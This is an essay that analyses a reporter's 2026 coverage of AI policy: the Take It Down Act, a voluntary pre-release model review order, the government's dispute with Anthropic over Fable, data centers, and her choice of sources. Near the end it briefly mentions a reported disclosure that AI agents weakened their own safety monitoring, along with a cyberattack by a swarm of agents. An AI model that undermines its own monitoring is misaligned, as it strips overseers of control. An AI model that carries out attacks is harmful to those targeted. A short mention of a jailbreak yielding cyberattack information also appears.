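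Feiner also explains how the law might be too weak. Some of Grok's images may not be explicit enough for the law to cover. It is unclear whether the owner of an AI tool can be criminally liable for what the tool produces, or whether the removal rule covers images that users generate privately. The one conviction she found in which the Justice Department said it had used the law was of an Ohio man who made sexual deepfakes to harass his victims.

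In the article, Feiner reports that a rule can threaten lawful speech and still miss some of the abuse that prompted it. Her reporting therefore doesn't fit a simple story in which Congress let social media grow unchecked and must now hurry to regulate AI.

### Where the comparison holds

Congress has been slow to regulate both social media and AI. Blumenthal was already citing KOSA as a remedy in 2023, and three years later congressional committees were still working on competing versions. Congress hasn't passed Altman's basic framework for AI either.

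The Take It Down Act is an exception. Miers traces it to an incident in October 2023, when classmates used AI to make fake sexual images of two high school students. Trump signed the act 19 months later. Congress can evidently move quickly when the harm is specific, many people sympathize with the victims, and the largest companies agree.

The comparison also applies to self-regulation. At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal hoped AI companies would act voluntarily where many social media platforms had not. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, AI companies can still choose whether to let the government examine their models before release. Feiner reports that two advocacy groups praised the order but wanted Congress to make protections mandatory.

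The comparison with social media works less well for AI's harms, because the history of social media offers little guidance on several of them. Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" about AI was the loss of jobs. Feiner's AI stories in spring 2026 were often about the water and electricity that data centers use, or about models that can find security flaws in software.

States have also moved earlier on AI. New York passed its chatbot bill less than four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas Durbin said the abuse of children on social media had gone almost two decades without his committee's attention. Many states had at least partly outlawed distributing intimate images without consent before the federal ban. A warning that AI faces no rules would therefore be misleading, although federal preemption could remove some existing ones.

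Liability differs too. A social media platform mostly carries what its users write, but a chatbot composes its own answers, which makes it harder for an AI company to argue that someone else is responsible for them. Altman conceded in 2023, according to CNBC, that Section 230 wouldn't necessarily cover those answers. In May 2026 Feiner reported on a lawsuit in which the family of a Florida State University shooting victim says ChatGPT's "defective" design helped the accused gunman. In a statement she quotes, OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual information available from public sources and didn't encourage illegal activity.

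## How does she present safety against competitiveness, and whom does she quote?

In May 2026 President Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI at the last minute because he worried it could "get in the way" of competing with China. He signed a revised version on 2 June. Feiner covered the signing and explained the delay in *Trump signs executive order to review AI models before they're released* (2026), which deals more directly with the tension between safety and competitiveness than her other AI articles from those weeks.

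### The executive order

The order tells federal agencies to work out how to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Companies that join the voluntary review up to 30 days before release can get certain confidentiality protections. The government must also prepare its own cyber defenses, especially for critical infrastructure. The order says it doesn't create mandatory licensing.

Feiner, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the postponed version would have had companies share models 14 to 90 days before release, so the longest review period fell by two-thirds. She reports the worry about China without testing it and doesn't say whether it caused the cut. A company that held back a finished model for 90 days could lose customers to a faster rival, including a Chinese one, but both versions were voluntary, so it could have declined to take part.

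She also gives readers a reason not to overrate the order, since five developers had accepted some government testing before Trump signed it. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) review models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) quotes the order's call for a "classified benchmarking process", but Feiner doesn't mention the secrecy. This omission matters because outsiders will struggle to check how the government judges a model if the process is secret.

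Feiner's own judgments are mostly about why the administration acted. She writes that it had until recently "downplayed safety concerns", that the order "reflects some willingness" to oversee AI companies, and that "one factor in this shift may be" Anthropic's release of Mythos. She adds that Mythos "seemed to" ease tensions between Anthropic and the administration, which had been in a legal battle over the use of AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. She attributes none of these statements to a source, but she hedges all except the first.

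Other reporters interpreted the order similarly. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) also called it a shift from a hands-off approach. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which drew on interviews with officials, linked the order to concern about Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also described the order as a victory for Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Feiner's explanation is reasonable, but she mentions only Anthropic's model and leaves out the internal White House politics.

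### The Fable dispute

Any improvement in relations between Anthropic and the administration was brief. On 12 June the government ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Verge (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company responded by shutting off both models for everyone. The government reportedly acted after Amazon researchers got Fable to give information that could help with cyberattacks. Anthropic called this a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that didn't justify recalling the model.

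China was now part of the case for restricting AI. The Verge relayed a Semafor report that the White House feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic said officials hadn't raised China in their discussions with the company. In May, Trump had cited competition with China as a reason to delay oversight. Officials can use the rivalry to argue for either policy, depending on whether they worry more about American companies slowing down or about China obtaining those companies' models.

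Feiner's available work mentions the dispute only once, in a quick post about a federal cybersecurity agency's access to Mythos, where she says most of the world had moved on to "the drama" over Fable. Her colleagues covered it instead. Nguyen (2026), in *Vibe-decoding the White House-Anthropic fight over Fable*, compared the competing accounts of what had happened, and Robert Hart wrote about the dispute as an argument for AI developed outside America. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with U.S. interests.

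The dispute also raised doubts about how voluntary the June order was. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said the plan to vet advanced models was "not voluntary at all". The government had used export controls, not the order, against Anthropic, so Feiner's description of the order's terms was still correct. But a company that had watched the government force a competitor's model off the market might be afraid to refuse a voluntary review.

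### What "safety" covers

In the executive order article, Feiner treats safety and security as almost the same thing. She says the administration had downplayed "safety concerns", but the order she presents as a change is about cybersecurity. A government could take software vulnerabilities seriously and still do little about chatbots that harm teenagers, so the shift may be narrower than her wording suggests. Michigan Public also blurs the distinction, calling the measure an "AI safety order" in its headline and describing "security threats" in the text.

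Feiner missed a detail that would have supported her point about the administration's earlier attitude. CAISI was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute when OpenAI and Anthropic made their 2024 agreements. She uses only the new name, so readers don't learn that the government dropped the word "safety".

In her other AI stories, safety mostly means protecting particular people, such as children who use chatbots or women whose images appear in sexual deepfakes. Feiner ends her article on the Take It Down Act by asking whether the law will "make the internet safer". She also covers harm to consumers, as in the lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT's design was defective. Her data center stories describe pollution, water use and electricity prices as burdens on communities or the environment but don't call them safety problems.

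Feiner's four AI-tagged articles from May and June 2026, and her quick posts from those months, do not mention loss of control over AI or human extinction. Those risks became much more prominent in September. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) described a "frenzy of headlines" about AI safety, including news of another cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI agents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that week titled "We Must Pace the Frontier".

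Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, argued that AI executives' talk of catastrophe was misdirection, and that the executives spoke as if someone else should prevent the danger. He also reported that voters at a New Jersey meeting asked their congresswoman about self-improving machines taking over the world.

No article by Feiner on this debate has surfaced, so it's unclear whether she would side with Barrett, take the warnings at face value or avoid the question. The Verge (2026) covered related events in October, including OpenAI's disclosure that AI agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, but those stories appear without bylines in the available feed.

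### Competitiveness as someone else's argument

Feiner usually makes clear who is claiming that a restriction would weaken the country. In June 2026, the Justice Department tried to intervene in an NAACP lawsuit and have it dismissed. The civil rights organization alleged that gas turbines at an xAI data center in Mississippi were illegally polluting the air. Feiner used the phrase "DOJ argues" to attribute to the department the claim that stopping xAI from using the turbines would endanger national security, because the company's chatbot "provides critical support for the Department of War's military operations."

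The attribution shows that this is the department's view, not hers, but it doesn't help readers judge the argument. Even if the military needs Grok, it may not need these turbines, since xAI might be able to get power elsewhere. She doesn't raise that possibility or include a response from the NAACP.

In another post that month, Feiner reported that three Republican lawmakers suspected foreign adversaries of encouraging opposition to data centers and had asked the Trump administration to brief them on any investigations. She calls the influence campaigns "alleged" and says the request followed a report from a bitcoin policy think tank and claims by Kevin O'Leary of *Shark Tank*. By naming these sources, she shows that the suspicion didn't start with an intelligence agency, but she doesn't describe the think tank's evidence.

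In her article on Google's water use, Feiner offers a more ordinary explanation for the opposition. She cites a Gallup poll in which more than 70 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area. Half of the respondents mentioned the effect on environmental resources, and 18 percent cited excessive water use. The poll shows that people can give practical reasons for objecting, though it doesn't rule out a foreign campaign that exploits those concerns.

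Feiner reports that officials invoke China and national security, but she doesn't explain in any of these items why someone might find the competitiveness argument persuasive or mistaken. The best version of the argument is that if China developed much more capable AI first, American rules on American companies wouldn't protect the public from it. Someone who believed this could support safety testing and still object to anything that slowed development by months. Critics could reply that the race gives companies an excuse to avoid regulation.

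### Who speaks in the AI articles

Feiner directly quotes 12 people or organizations across the four AI-tagged articles, counting a company's staff as one source and excluding other news outlets. She quotes Trump in two of the articles, which brings the total to 13 appearances.

| Article | Officials | Companies | Trade groups | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Trump, Federal Trade Commission | Snap, Meta | None | Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, Electronic Frontier Foundation |
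| Executive order | Trump | Anthropic | None | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Alliance for Secure AI |
| Google's water use | None | Google | None | None |
| New York data center ban | Governor's office | None | Long Island Association | None |

Officials, companies and advocates each appear four times, and a trade group appears once. Feiner quotes no legislators or affected people, and nobody she identifies as an academic. Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, is also a law professor, but Feiner presents her only as an advocate. In the New York story, Feiner paraphrases the lawmakers behind the ban and mentions residents' concerns about a proposed 180-megawatt project in Albany.

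These gaps may not reflect how she usually works, because four articles are too few to establish her normal mix of sources. Her article on Microsoft relies heavily on a law professor, and she interviewed the Columbia researcher who led the study of employee monitoring. Adding her 2025 article on the state AI law moratorium would also change the totals, because she quotes Representative Ro Khanna throughout it.

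Only two of the 13 appearances seem to come from interviews. Feiner says that she interviewed Google's Ben Townsend, and her long quotations from Franks read like an interview too. Five others came from comments or statements by the governor's office, Snap, Meta, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI. An organization can send the same statement to many reporters, so a statement is weaker evidence that Feiner sought out a particular view than an interview is.

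Another five appearances come from speeches or published documents, such as Trump's order and the Federal Trade Commission's letters to companies. The last appearance is by Stacey Sikes of the Long Island Association, who opposed New York's data center ban in comments to *Politico*. Feiner also links to *Politico* for Trump's concern about China, so she relies on another outlet for both people who object to a restriction on economic or competitive grounds. In her own reporting, she quotes Franks at length, who objects to the Take It Down Act's removal rule mainly because of how the government might use it.

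### The executive order and Google's water

Feiner ends the executive order article with two advocates, Brad Carson of ARI and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. Carson jokes that the White House is "officially Mythos-pilled", and Steinhauser says his group is pleased that the administration is taking the risks seriously. Both urge Congress to make protections mandatory.

She writes that the order won praise "even" from groups that oppose restrictions on state AI laws. The word makes some sense because these groups had disagreed with the administration about preemption, but they also want more oversight of AI, so their support for a first step isn't surprising. An AI company deciding whether to hand over its model, or a critic who thought the order went too far, would have told readers more about the order's likely effects.

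Feiner does include some opposition to regulation, however. Near the top, she quotes the order's line against "overly burdensome regulation". In total she quotes 36 words from the order and Trump and 21 from the two advocates. The article has no independent source on the administration's side, and it ends without a response to the advocates' call for mandatory rules.

Carson's organization, ARI, is a recurring source, since Feiner also drew on it in her 2025 coverage of preemption. There is less evidence that Steinhauser is a regular source. Feiner quotes neither man in the other three AI-tagged articles.

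The balance is very different in *AI has a water problem — Google thinks it has a fix*, where all of the roughly 200 quoted words come from two Google executives. They promote five commitments, including a 2030 goal of replenishing more water than the company's data centers use. Google also announced $17 million for water projects in seven states.

Feiner voices the skepticism herself, writing that Google is "touting" its efforts amid a backlash and that some researchers consider its earlier estimates of AI's water use misleading because they left out indirect use. Townsend replies that Google accounts for water used off-site "to the best of our ability" and accepts that some of the public's worries about water are valid.

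The article would have benefited from an independent expert. Feiner cites a study that found AI uses as much water each year as people worldwide drink from bottles. Google's Bikash Koley says American data centers use less than 1 percent of the water Americans put on their lawns. These comparisons make the water use sound enormous or trivial, but a town can't use either to work out how much of its own supply a new data center would take. An expert could also have examined Koley's claim that cooling with water can cut a data center's energy use by about 10 percent compared with air cooling. If he is right, saving water might mean using more electricity.

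The type of story explains much of the difference between the two articles. The Verge published the executive order story on the afternoon Trump signed it, when short statements from advocacy groups were easy to get. The Google story appeared at 5 a.m. on the day of the company's announcement, so Feiner had probably interviewed Townsend beforehand. A company that gives an early interview about its own plans will naturally supply many of the quotes.

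It doesn't explain everything. If Feiner did have advance notice from Google, she may also have had time to call a water researcher. She could also have added a critic's comment to the executive order story later, as she added the governor's comment to the New York article and a company's statement to the one on employee monitoring.

The count partly reflects which sources make themselves available to reporters. Google can offer executives for interviews and ARI can send out a statement within hours, but a reporter has to find the residents of Albany. The count doesn't reveal Feiner's personal views on regulation.
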